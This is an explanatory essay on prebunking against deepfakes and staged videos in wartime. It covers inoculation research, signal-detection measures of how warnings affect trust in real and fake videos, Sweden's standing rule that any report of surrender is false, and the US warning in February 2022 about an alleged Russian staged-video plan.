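# Prebunking against deepfakes in war and crisis: can governments warn people in advance?

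## What prebunking is and how its success is measured

Prebunking means warning people about a deception, or refuting it, before they meet it. Psychologists developed the theory behind it in the 1960s to explain how people resist persuasion, and researchers revived it from about 2017 as a defence against false news online. Governments have since become interested because AI can now imitate their leaders. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which covers all images, audio and video that AI has made or altered.

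Suppose a government at war expects the enemy to release a fake video of its president announcing surrender. Ukraine's government warned of such a video before one of President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared in March 2022 (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*). The government can describe the expected video and deny it in advance. It can also warn people that such fakes exist, teach them how forgers work, or state as a rule that every surrender message is false. Or it can wait and deny the video once it is out.

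Early warnings about deepfakes may also make people distrust real videos. Citizens who have heard many times that video is easy to fake might disbelieve the real president when she orders an evacuation. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described a related problem, the liar's dividend, which is the advantage someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. According to Twomey and colleagues' summary of their account, the dividend grows with public awareness of deepfakes, so a warning campaign could add to it. Evaluating a warning therefore requires measuring its effect on belief in both fake and real videos. Much of the early research on prebunking looked closely only at belief in fakes.

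### Inoculation theory

Most prebunking draws on psychological inoculation, a theory developed by the American social psychologist William McGuire. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against their beliefs, so a belief that nobody around them questions stays strong but undefended. He compared someone with such a belief to a person raised in a germ-free environment. Exposure to a weakened version of the opposing argument, along with a rebuttal, should prompt them to prepare a defence.

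An inoculation combines threat, the person's sense that a belief is open to attack, with refutation in advance, in which the person meets a weak form of the expected argument and learns what is wrong with it. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives a template for each part, "people may try to manipulate you by saying X" for the threat and "this is not true, because Y" for the refutation. More alarm does not reliably produce more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* treats threat as a threshold that a message must cross to trigger the person's defences.

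McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the theory on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He picked four health beliefs that students took for granted, among them that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and measured agreement on a scale from 1 to 15. Agreement averaged 12.44 for beliefs he left alone and 9.94 for beliefs challenged by a 600-word attack. When students had first read a refutation of the arguments in the attack, the average was 12.16, so the refutation had prevented nearly all of the damage. When the attack used arguments that the refutation had not covered, the average was 9.96, about the same as with no defence.

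That last figure should worry a government that has to guess which fake is coming, but McGuire did not treat it as final. Two earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, had found protection against new arguments as well. He suggested that people need time to gather their own reasons, and that their motive to do so later fades. Giving people reasons immediately also helped. Students who read a refutation plus material supporting the belief averaged 11.25 after an attack with new arguments. Supporting material alone raised agreement to 13.48 before any attack, but the attack brought it down to 10.54. People's confidence after a campaign is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist.

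In the same experiment, prebunking had no advantage over debunking, which means correcting a false message after it has spread. Students who read the refutation after the attack averaged 12.31, compared with 12.16 for those who read it before. Later comparisons conflict, with some favouring debunking and others prebunking, according to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The stronger case for acting early is practical. Everyone in a laboratory reads the correction, but *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* points out that fact checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to the falsehood, and that a false claim can linger in memory even after a successful correction. A denial can also come too late to do much good, for example the morning after a soldier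 has obeyed a fake order to surrender.

The basic effect held up when Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities. Two to seven days after the treatment, the students read strong attacks on two widely held beliefs, one about antibiotics and one about investment in education. Agreement fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale among inoculated students, by 2.22 among untreated students and by 2.40 among those who had read only supporting material. Inoculation reduced the drop in agreement but did not prevent it, and for the antibiotics belief alone, inoculated students did not do significantly better than untreated students.

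It is less clear how far this applies to a deepfake of a president. McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody disputed, and he cautioned against extending the results to controversial beliefs or to other kinds of attack. The attacks he studied were also arguments. A fake surrender video contains hardly any argument and works, if at all, because viewers think the president is speaking, so the refutation they need is a reason to doubt the recording.

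### From single claims to techniques

Two climate experiments in 2017 extended inoculation to online misinformation. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 online participants what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A message putting the figure at 97% raised the average estimate by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when participants then read a real petition claiming that over 31,000 scientists dissented.

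The researchers tested two inoculations, each given between the message and the petition. The short one warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement among scientists, and repeated that there is almost none. It preserved about a third of the gain. The longer one added specific criticisms of the petition, such as that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and preserved about two-thirds. Detail seems to help, although the people who got the longer version also read the short one, so they received more inoculation overall.

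In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a warning about a method of deception rather than a single claim. Participants read a news article that gave contrarian scientists as much space as mainstream ones. The article alone lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement to 63.5%, compared with 68.9% in a control group. Another group read the same article after learning about an example from a different subject, in which the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. This group's average estimate was 70.0%.

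The browser game Bad News takes this further by having players act as producers of fake news. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes the six techniques they practise: polarisation, appeals to emotion, conspiracy theories, trolling, deflecting blame and impersonation through fake accounts. If such training works, one lesson can protect players against falsehoods that nobody has predicted.

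Fransen and colleagues object that training people to spot manipulation techniques leaves out an essential part of McGuire's treatment, strengthening a belief that people already held on a particular topic. A person can recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it.

### Four kinds of warning

A government that expects a deepfake can choose among four kinds of message, which differ in how much they ask people to distrust.

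In a specific warning, officials describe the fake they expect: "You may soon see a video of the president announcing our surrender. It is a forgery, and she will not surrender." This comes closest to McGuire's design, since people learn both that an attack is coming and why they should reject it. It also depends on officials correctly predicting what the fake will show.

In a general warning, officials tell people that deepfakes exist and can deceive, without naming a particular one: "AI can now copy anyone's face and voice, so be careful what you believe." The warning covers every possible fake and alerts people to the threat, but it refutes nothing and gives them no way to tell a forgery from a real recording. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both false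 and true headlines.

Technique-based prebunking teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation. For example, it might warn that forgers often show an official demanding immediate action so that people have no time to check. The value of such a warning depends on how often honest messages share the feature it describes, and real evacuation orders also demand immediate action.

A standing rule is a permanent instruction to treat a class of messages as false, whoever appears to deliver them, such as "Any order to stop fighting is false, even if it seems to come from the president." People who follow the rule do not have to judge whether a video is real. They will reject every fake in the class, but they would also reject a real order, so the rule is safe only if no real order of that kind will ever come.

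### Counting errors on both sides

Psychologists separate two things a warning can change. Discernment is the ability to tell fake from real, which researchers can measure only by testing people on both. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "fake" or "real", whatever the item is. The methods for separating them come from signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will miss no aircraft, but the reports won't help anyone tell aircraft from other blips.

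Suppose a group of people watches 100 fake videos and 100 real ones and flags those it thinks are fake. A flagged fake is a hit, and a flagged real video is a false alarm. Before any warning, the group has 50 hits and 20 false alarms. After warning A, it has 70 hits and 20 false alarms. After warning B, it has 70 hits and 40 false alarms.

| | Fakes flagged | Real videos flagged | Correct answers out of 200 | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
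|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 50 | 20 | 130 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After warning A | 70 | 20 | 150 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| After warning B | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

The last two columns are based on a simple model in which each video seems fake to the viewer to some degree. These impressions vary around one average for real videos and a higher one for fakes, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The viewer flags as fake any video above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is positive when the viewer is reluctant to call a video fake and negative when the viewer does so readily.

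Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by way of the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(0.50) is 0. The other values needed here are z(0.70) = 0.524, z(0.40) = −0.253 and z(0.20) = −0.842. The formulas are

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Before any warning, d′ is 0 − (−0.842), or 0.84, and c is 0.842 / 2, or 0.42. After warning A, d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or 1.37, which means people have become better at telling the two kinds of video apart. After warning B, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or 0.78, slightly lower than at the start, while c has dropped from 0.42 to −0.14. Warning B has only made people more suspicious. They catch 20 more fakes but also reject 20 more real videos, so they give as many correct answers as before.

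The criterion, c, also fell from 0.42 to 0.16 after warning A, even though people flagged no more real videos. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, it changes when the curves move apart, even if viewers judge real videos the same way. A shift in c alone therefore does not prove that people have become more distrustful, so researchers also need to check the false-alarm rate.

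A researcher who showed people only the 100 fakes would record a rise from 50 to 70 in both cases and could not tell A from B. The difference between them grows outside the laboratory, because most videos are real. Suppose 10 of 1,000 videos are fake and the same invented rates apply. With Warning A, people identify 7 fakes instead of 5 and still reject 198 real videos. With Warning B, they also identify 7 fakes but reject 396 real videos, which is 198 more mistakes in exchange for two more fakes identified. Warning B could still be worth giving if believing one fake did more than 99 times the harm of doubting one real video. That is conceivable for a false surrender but hard to imagine for most wartime footage.

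### The dispute over Bad News

This distinction has divided research on prebunking since 2023. An early test of Bad News by Basol and colleagues asked players to rate 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, and drew its conclusions from the false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham went back to five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, and separated discernment from response bias. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games had not improved discernment. Players had simply become readier to answer "false" to everything, as after warning B. (The two authors count a true item judged true as a hit, the reverse of the example above, so what they call "conservative" responding is a greater readiness to say "false".)

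In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams in Canada repeated the Basol experiment with 353 participants, using 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. After the game, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, much as in the original study, and belief in the true tweets fell by 0.51. One team found a significantly larger drop for false tweets, but across all four teams the players were no better than a control group at telling true from false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend that researchers judge every intervention by how well people tell true content from false.

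Proponents of inoculation have since tested it by the critics' own standard. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment between reliable and unreliable news without increasing response bias, the same pattern as warning A.

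The larger body of data favours the proponents, but all 33 experiments came from one extended research group, as Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Adding participants would not fix this weakness. If the false items in the experiments shared some unrealistically obvious sign of falsity, people could learn to spot that sign without getting better at spotting misinformation elsewhere. Stafford knows of no such flaw. He also counts a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as evidence against inoculation, but *From emergence to amplification* describes it as a study of fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The Canadian replications are more direct independent evidence, but they are small and cover only one game.

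Researchers in these experiments also directly asked people to judge each item. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculated people recognise manipulation techniques better when asked about them. It is less certain whether they also notice the techniques unprompted while scrolling through a feed, which is how most of them would come across a deepfake of a president.

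## Sweden's standing rule that any report of surrender is false

People scrolling through a feed can apply a standing rule with less effort than a lesson in manipulation techniques. Sweden has had such a rule, with interruptions, since the Second World War. The current wording is "Alla uppgifter om att motståndet ska upphöra är falska" ("All reports that resistance is to cease are false"). The officers who wrote the first version meant it to stop genuine surrender orders as well as forged ones.

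### From army order to household booklet

*Förfäras ej* (Tubin, 2003), a history published by Sweden's psychological defence agency, traces the rule to a standing order of November 1942, when Germany occupied Norway and Denmark. Two colonels on the Defence Staff, Carl August Ehrensvärd and Nils Swedlund, drafted it. The order required resistance in every situation and added that "every message that resistance is to be given up is false". The commander-in-chief, Olof Thörnell, wanted milder wording. He objected that the government might one day want to stop fighting, and that an order from headquarters must not prevent it. The colonels replied that they intended exactly that, since neither a weak government nor a weak commander-in-chief should be able to give in. The government approved the text, but Thörnell refused to publish it.

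The public read the rule the following year in a booklet called *Om kriget kommer* ("If war comes"). The State Information Board, a wartime agency, sent it to every household with a royal letter of authority dated 17 June 1943. The booklet also told people in occupied territory to treat any new instruction from a Swedish governor, mayor or other local official as false. Tubin is sure that this rule reflected experience in Norway, where Vidkun Quisling led a government that collaborated with the Germans.

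The booklet also told civil authorities to leave areas that the enemy might occupy. If they did, no legitimate official would remain, and people could safely reject any instructions issued there. The government had no similar way to guarantee the surrender rule, which would hold only as long as the government kept fighting.

Norway later dealt with a related problem, the absence of orders. When Germany invaded in April 1940, many Norwegian officers received no orders and gave up without a fight. In 1949 the government issued a directive setting out in advance what commanders must do in an attack, and military offices kept it on the wall throughout the Cold War. The directive was for officers and officials, whereas the Swedish booklet was for everyone.

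Sweden's civil defence board and Defence Staff printed three million copies of a new edition in 1952, and a third household edition followed in 1961. The government then held the booklet in reserve, partly to save money and partly because sending it out might cause needless alarm. It put most of the text in telephone directories from 1970 and printed small reference editions in 1978, 1983, 1987 and 1989.

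By the 1970s officials were asking whether the rule was too categorical, and whether a government could tell soldiers and resistance fighters to carry on indefinitely. Tubin writes that this reminded people of the isolated Japanese soldiers who went on fighting the Second World War for decades because the emperor's order to surrender had not reached them. The 1978 edition omitted the rule. But the psychological defence staff expected an enemy to interfere with orders at every opportunity, and they restored the rule in the next two editions, extending it to messages that mobilisation was to stop. For the 1989 edition Tubin, then the agency's head of information, rewrote it in simple Swedish that ended "IT IS FALSE! DON'T BELIEVE IT!" By 2003 the rule was no longer in the telephone directory, and he thought such a call to readiness would now invite ridicule.

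### The brochures of 2018 and 2024

The rule came back in 2018, when the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) revived the household mailing. The agency planned to send paper copies to 4.8 million households between 28 May and 3 June, according to The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018). The rule is on page 12 of MSB's *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2018), right after a promise that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks it. The English edition reads, "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false."

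From 18 November 2024 the agency sent out 5.2 million copies of a new edition, which MSB's *Snart landar broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer* counts as the fifth household brochure since the war. The new edition moved the rule forward to page 5 and kept its Swedish wording, but the translators changed the English. In MSB's *In case of crisis or war* (2024), the promise is "If Sweden is attacked, we will never surrender", and the rule is "Any suggestion to the contrary is false."

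The new English wording is punchier but less exact. The Swedish sentence covers a fake video announcing a ceasefire, because the video is plainly a report that resistance is to cease. Someone who read only the English might decide that a ceasefire is not a surrender, so the rule doesn't apply.

The agency's 2018 edition had a page on false information, which did not mention manipulated video. It suggested asking who sent a message, whether the source was credible and whether the information appeared anywhere else. The 2024 edition lists fake images, videos and voice recordings among the methods that foreign powers use to influence Swedes, though its page on the subject does not mention AI. It advises readers to be wary of content that provokes a strong reaction, compare several sources and, when something serious has happened, check with official ones.

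This advice is on page 22, far from the surrender rule, and the agency does not connect the two. The general advice relies on official sources, but the surrender rule applies even when the message comes from one. A reader who remembered only the advice might believe a surrender announcement on a hijacked government website.

It is unclear how many Swedes know the rule. MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,009 members of a web panel, in which 64% had looked at the brochure's contents by January 2025, but it gives no figure for the surrender rule. The answers on another subject give some idea of how much people learn from a mailing. The brochure explains that everyone has a duty to serve in Sweden's defence from the year they turn 16 to the year they turn 70. The share who agreed that this was so rose from 42% before the mailing to 49% afterwards.

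The surrender rule is shorter and more striking, so people may remember it better. However, Tubin recalls that although the old booklets had pictures of the various alarm signals, every study found people could not tell the signals apart.

Academic work on the brochure has focused on preparedness. For *Staten som kommunikatör*, Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019) surveyed a panel immediately before the 2018 campaign and again two weeks after it, asking among other things about responsibility for civil preparedness. For *Effekter av broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer*, Dahdouh (2026) collected 402 survey responses to study how trust in the authorities relates to household preparedness. Nobody appears to have tested whether the rule makes people reject a fake surrender. The rule is also untested in war, because no country has attacked Sweden since the colonels wrote it.

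### Why better fakes do not weaken the rule

The case for the rule therefore rests on how it works. A detection lesson teaches people to look for flaws in a recording, such as lips that do not match the words, and it loses its value as forgers remove those flaws. In the invented example above, people who saw warning A flagged 70 of 100 fakes and 20 of 100 real videos. If fakes became indistinguishable from real footage and viewers kept judging as before, they would flag only 20 of the 100 fakes, and their sensitivity, d′, would fall from 1.37 to 0.

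People who followed the surrender rule would reject all 100 fake surrenders before and after the improvement, because they would judge what the speaker announces, not how the recording looks. The rule also does not depend on good intelligence about a particular video, whereas a specific warning like Ukraine's in March 2022 does.

The rule also covers authentic recordings. If an enemy captured the prime minister and forced her to read out a surrender on camera, neither a detector nor an expert would find the recording fake. People following the rule would still ignore it, because the government had declared in advance that any such message would have no authority.

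In signal detection terms, the rule creates an extreme response bias towards judging messages false, without improving people's ability to tell true messages from false ones. The bias applies only to reports of surrender, which is the rule's main advantage over a general warning, provided the suspicion doesn't spread. Swedes who learn to disbelieve their prime minister on surrender might also begin to doubt her on other subjects, and no one has measured whether they do.

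Whether it is worth rejecting real surrender announcements along with the fakes depends on how likely a real one is and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a surrender message is real, F the harm from obeying a fake one and R the harm from ignoring a real one. Rejecting all such messages does less expected harm than believing them all when

pR < (1 − p)F

If obeying a fake surrender message and ignoring a real one are equally harmful, the rule is better as long as the message is more likely to be fake than real. If obeying a fake is nine times as harmful as ignoring a real message, the rule is better until the probability that the message is real reaches 90%. The rule is easy to justify early in an invasion, because obeying a fake could mean losing the country and a government that has just begun to fight is unlikely to surrender. After two years of war, with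 negotiators already meeting, a real announcement is much more probable and the rule is harder to defend.

### A promise that binds the government

Thörnell's objection still applies. Neither modern brochure includes an exception to the rule, so a government that wanted to end a war would have to persuade people to believe a message it had told them to reject. Publishing a procedure for cancelling the rule would not work, because the enemy would read it and imitate it. The government would probably have to pass orders in person down the chain of command and wait for everyone else to accept that the war was over once the front went quiet, which would take longest for isolated fighters.

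The colonels saw this as a strength, because an invader gains less by threatening or capturing a government that cannot easily make its people stop fighting. But an elected government may have good reasons to accept a ceasefire, and the rule could make its announcement look like a forgery. The rule would also create a liar's dividend for anyone who wanted the war to continue, such as a commander, who could dismiss the real announcement as fake and cite the government's brochure as proof.

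The promise also has to be credible before the war. Someone who doubts that Sweden would fight to the end has little reason to think every report of surrender is false. In MSB's survey, 86% of respondents considered Sweden worth defending against a military attack, and 76% said they were willing to help defend it in a civilian role. These figures are encouraging for the agency, but they measure respondents' own attitudes, and people can be willing to fight without trusting their leaders to hold out.

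A government cannot easily wait until a crisis to make the promise convincing. When Tubin looked into printing the 1989 booklet for every household, he found that arranging paper and printing capacity alone would take at least a few months, and that there were no ready-made address lists. Planners had assumed for years that they could send it out as soon as tension rose. Publishing online is faster but may reach far fewer people. According to MSB, readers had downloaded the 2024 edition about 55,000 times before the 5.2 million printed copies went out.

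The rule has to reach people in peacetime, when it may seem absurd or frightening. In MSB's survey, 39% of respondents said they felt worried when the 2024 brochure arrived, up from 24% in 2018. The agency had expected the rise and attributed it to the worsening security situation.

### Messages the rule cannot cover

A forger who knows the rule can choose a message it does not cover. In the editions of the 1980s, the rule also applied to any report that mobilisation was to stop, but the agency did not restore that part in 2018 or 2024. The current wording therefore does not cover a fake order telling reservists to stay at home in the last days before an attack. It also does not cover a fake video claiming that the government has fled, or one showing a general ordering a brigade to pull back.

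Sweden could extend the rule to mobilisation again, but not to evacuation orders, which it may need to issue. In the 2024 brochure, MSB asks people to turn on the public radio channel P4 in an evacuation and follow the authorities' instructions. If MSB had taught people that all evacuation orders were false, some would stay in the path of an attack or a flood.

For these messages, people can rely on the channel instead. The agency names P4 as the official channel for emergency information, which it promises will keep broadcasting in war. Someone who sees an evacuation video on social media can check whether P4 is giving the same order, without having to decide whether the video is real. This works only if people check and the enemy has not silenced or taken over P4. The authorities also send warnings through apps and text messages, which gives forgers more formats to copy.

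Fake atrocity videos are harder to deal with than fake reports of surrender. No radio channel can settle by its own authority whether soldiers killed civilians in a village. Soldiers do commit atrocities in wars, so a government that declared all such footage false in advance would protect the perpetrators. For these videos, the brochure offers only general advice about checking sources, and people have to weigh the evidence for each one themselves.

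## The US disclosure of an alleged Russian plan for a staged video, February 2022

In February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US officials said Russia was preparing to film a fake massacre, and they asked the world in advance not to believe the video.

On 3 February, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby accused Russia of planning to fake an attack by Ukrainian forces on Russian territory or Russian-speaking people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. says new intel shows Russia plotting a false flag attack* (2022), the alleged plan involved a graphic propaganda video with staged explosions, corpses, actors playing mourners, and planted military equipment of the kind Ukraine used. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said the equipment might include Turkish-made Bayraktar drones, which Ukraine had flown against pro-Russian separatists. The Alliance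 for Securing Democracy's *U.S. warns Russia may use fake video as pretext* reports that US officials also said Russian military intelligence had helped plan the video and the Kremlin meant to use it to accuse Ukraine of genocide.

Officials were less definite about how far the plan had gone. *Russia plans fake video as pretext for Ukraine invasion, U.S. claims* (2022) reports that Jonathan Finer, the deputy national security adviser, called it "an option under consideration". A later history, *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), describes Russia as already putting the equipment and drones in place, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's same-day report describes this only as something Russia would do.

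The alleged plan was to film real actors and real corpses, not to make a deepfake, so software that looks for traces of AI would have found nothing. The case still matters for warnings about impersonation, because a government that expects a deepfake of its president is in much the same position. It says it knows what the enemy is preparing, usually cannot show how it knows, and wants people to reject the fake on sight. A staged massacre is harder to refute afterwards, though, because no one person can disprove it by appearing in person, as a president can with a deepfake of himself.

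### A winter of disclosures

The warning was part of a campaign that had begun two months earlier. In November 2021 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told NATO ambassadors that Russia might invade Ukraine. By Jones's account, French and German officials were unconvinced, partly because the United States would not share all its evidence. President Joe Biden then had the intelligence agencies declassify some of what they knew. White House staff and other officials proposed items for release, and the agencies decided which ones they could publish without exposing their sources.

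On 3 December US officials gave The Washington Post a document and satellite photographs that pointed to an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 14 January they said Russia had sent operatives into eastern Ukraine to carry out a false-flag operation, an attack staged so that the other side gets the blame. Six days later they named four people they accused of working for Russia, including two sitting members of Ukraine's parliament. Britain separately described a plot to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv. The US warned about the video as Russia's parliament was preparing to consider recognising the separatist regions as independent.

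In Michigan Public's *As Russia threatens Ukraine, the U.S. 'pre-bunks' Russian propaganda* (2022), Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher at the Wilson Center in Washington, said that the US campaign could be called "pre-bunking". Outsiders could check some of the campaign's claims more easily than others. Journalists and independent analysts could see the troop build-up near the border in commercial satellite photographs, but such images could not confirm the alleged plan to make a film.

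### The request for evidence

State Department spokesman Ned Price repeated the accusation on the afternoon of 3 February. According to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022), Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked him for proof, and Price replied that the information came from declassified intelligence. When Lee asked where that intelligence was, Price answered, "I just delivered it," and offered to have his opening statement printed out.

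Lee objected that a statement was not evidence. He cited the United States' mistaken claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the assurances that Kabul would not fall to the Taliban. Price said the government had to protect its sources and declassified information only when it was confident in it. When Lee persisted, Price suggested that anyone who doubted the US and British governments could "find solace" in what the Russians were saying. That was a poor answer, because Lee had said he was not claiming the accusation was false.

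The next day Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, took a softer line. She welcomed hard questions and said the administration would prefer to release as much of the underlying information as it could (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2022). She also said Russia had done such things before, which gave people a reason to believe the accusation that did not depend on secret sources. Russian state television, for example, had falsely reported that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a three-year-old boy. Such precedents make a staged video more plausible, but they cannot prove that Russia was planning this one.

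In *Declassified Intelligence*, freelance journalist Miller (2022) describes filing a freedom of information request for the records behind Price's statement. She reasoned that the government could release the records if it had declassified them. The State Department later estimated that it would finish processing the request by 30 August 2024, two and a half years after the invasion.

Russia denied the claims. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called them "nonsense", and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, advised reporters not to take anyone's word on such matters, especially the State Department's. The Moscow Times' *Russia rejects nonsense US claim of false flag plot to attack Ukraine* (2022) adds that the separatists accused US, British and Estonian media of preparing fake stories.

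Russia had been issuing similar warnings for some time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2022) collected statements in which Russian officials and state media predicted that Ukraine or the West would stage terrorist attacks, chemical attacks or sniper fire to start a war. Each government said it expected the other side to fake an atrocity, but neither would provide proof, so which one people believed depended on which they already trusted.

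### When the predicted video does not appear

Price said the US went public to deter Russia from making the video and, if Russia released it anyway, to ensure that people would recognise it as a fabricated pretext. Only the second aim is prebunking. If the warning deters Russia, no video appears, and nobody finds out whether the public would have rejected it.

Price also said that if Russia did not go ahead, this would not show that it had never planned to. Lee replied that the claim was then "unprovable". Both had a point. A video with fake mourners and Bayraktar drones would have confirmed the claim almost completely. The absence of a video is much weaker evidence against it, and the better the warning deters, the weaker that evidence is.

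Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that the plan is real. If it is real, the video has a probability v of appearing despite the warning, and if it is not, no such video appears. Once enough time has passed without a video, the probability that the plan was real becomes

p(1 − v) / (1 − pv)

Suppose a hypothetical listener is 70% confident that the plan was real, and let v be the chance that a real plan produces a video despite the warning. If warnings rarely deter and v is 80%, the listener's confidence should fall to 32% when no video appears. If warnings usually deter and v is 20%, it should fall only to 65%. If warnings always deter, it should stay at 70%. So the more effective officials believe their warnings are, the less a failed prediction should count against them. This reasoning is valid, but a government that had invented the plan could use it too.

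Even if the plan was real, its abandonment would not prove that the warning worked. Price had called the video one of several options, and Russia may have preferred another. In *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a study for NATO's centre on strategic communications, Nilsson (2025) makes the general point that when deterrence succeeds, usually nothing happens. Outsiders seldom see how the adversary reached its decision, so they can rarely tell what caused it.

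The full production that Kirby described is not known to have appeared before Russia invaded on 24 February, and the warning may have stopped it. But Russia still invented pretexts. Jones records that in the last days before the invasion, Russia blamed Ukraine for provocations that included a car bombing in the Donets Basin and falsely claimed that Ukrainians were staging a radioactive incident. Nilsson therefore goes too far in concluding that the disclosures forced Russia to attack without the cover of fabricated pretexts.

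The invasion made the accusation look more credible in hindsight. Russia had denied any plan to attack, so it had an obvious use for a pretext. But the invasion did not prove the accusation, since the US intelligence agencies that correctly predicted it also expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. Nilsson observes that if Russia had called off the invasion, critics would probably have accused Washington and London of crying wolf, even though the disclosures might have prevented the war.

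### Claims of success and the memory of Iraq

Officials judged the campaign a success. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, was convinced that exposing President Vladimir Putin's plans had delayed the invasion, and Kirby thought that the United States had outpaced Russia in the information contest. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, largely agrees. He argues that speaking first allowed the administration to define the crisis, and he cites intercepts suggesting that the leaks unsettled Russian officers. *Open Secrets*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, calls the strategy "very effective" and credits it with helping the United States rally its allies quickly.

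Much of this support is less independent than it looks. Jones took Blinken's and Kirby's judgments from interviews that Politico published a year after the invasion, so the people who ran the campaign were also judging it. Nilsson worked from published articles and news reports. Teirila (2024), in *Deterrence by Exposure*, examines why Western governments published the intelligence and compares the case with the preparations for the Iraq war. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* states that existing research has shown disclosure can counter disinformation. These works can establish what governments released and why, but to show that the releases changed what people believed, they would need to measure beliefs and include a comparison group that had not heard the warning.

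The allies' unity is a weak substitute for such measurements. The United States secretly briefed France and Germany for a month before it began its public disclosures, and they agreed at most to plan for an invasion while continuing to disagree about whether one was coming. Nilsson dates the disclosures' powerful unifying effect to after 24 February, when Russian troops were already in Ukraine. The invasion would have united the allies to some extent even without the disclosures.

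Sceptics had good reason to remain unconvinced. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council what he presented as intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The weapons did not exist, and Nilsson describes the damage to American credibility as lasting for decades. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, defended the 2022 claims, telling NPR that the United States and Britain could not have revealed such details without good insight into Russian planning. His argument is only moderately strong, because Powell's presentation was detailed too. Powell also gave the public far more to examine than Price did and was still wrong, so publishing evidence helps only if outsiders can test it.

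Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, feared that American predictions of an invasion would cause panic and wreck the economy. On the day of Kirby's announcement, his defence minister called the probability of an invasion "low". Ukrainians deciding whether to prepare therefore heard opposite advice from their own government and the United States. Rid warned that Western governments would also help Russia if they exaggerated the success of its disinformation. Former Soviet-bloc operatives had told him that they used to exaggerate their own successes.

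### Evidence on what people believed

No survey appears to have measured whether Kirby's warning changed anyone's beliefs. The American public had little confidence in its source. Miller's request cites a September 2021 Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans, a record low, trusted the federal government to handle international problems.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from large surveys that Chaudoin and Lim ran in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia, countries whose support in the conflict might go either way. Some participants read that the International Criminal Court had accused Russia of violating international law, and others read the same accusation from the United States. The court's accusation persuaded some groups. The American accusation did not persuade people and often backfired, which the researchers attribute to the United States' lack of credibility as an accuser.

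The experiments tested accusations about breaches of law, not predictions of a fake video, so they cannot show that the February warning backfired. They suggest that a warning's effect depends heavily on who gives it. This is a concern for any government that relies on secret evidence, because its audience has little besides the source to judge by. In countries that distrust Washington, the warning might have worked better coming from a body that people there regarded as neutral, if one had been able to see the intelligence and willing to vouch for it.

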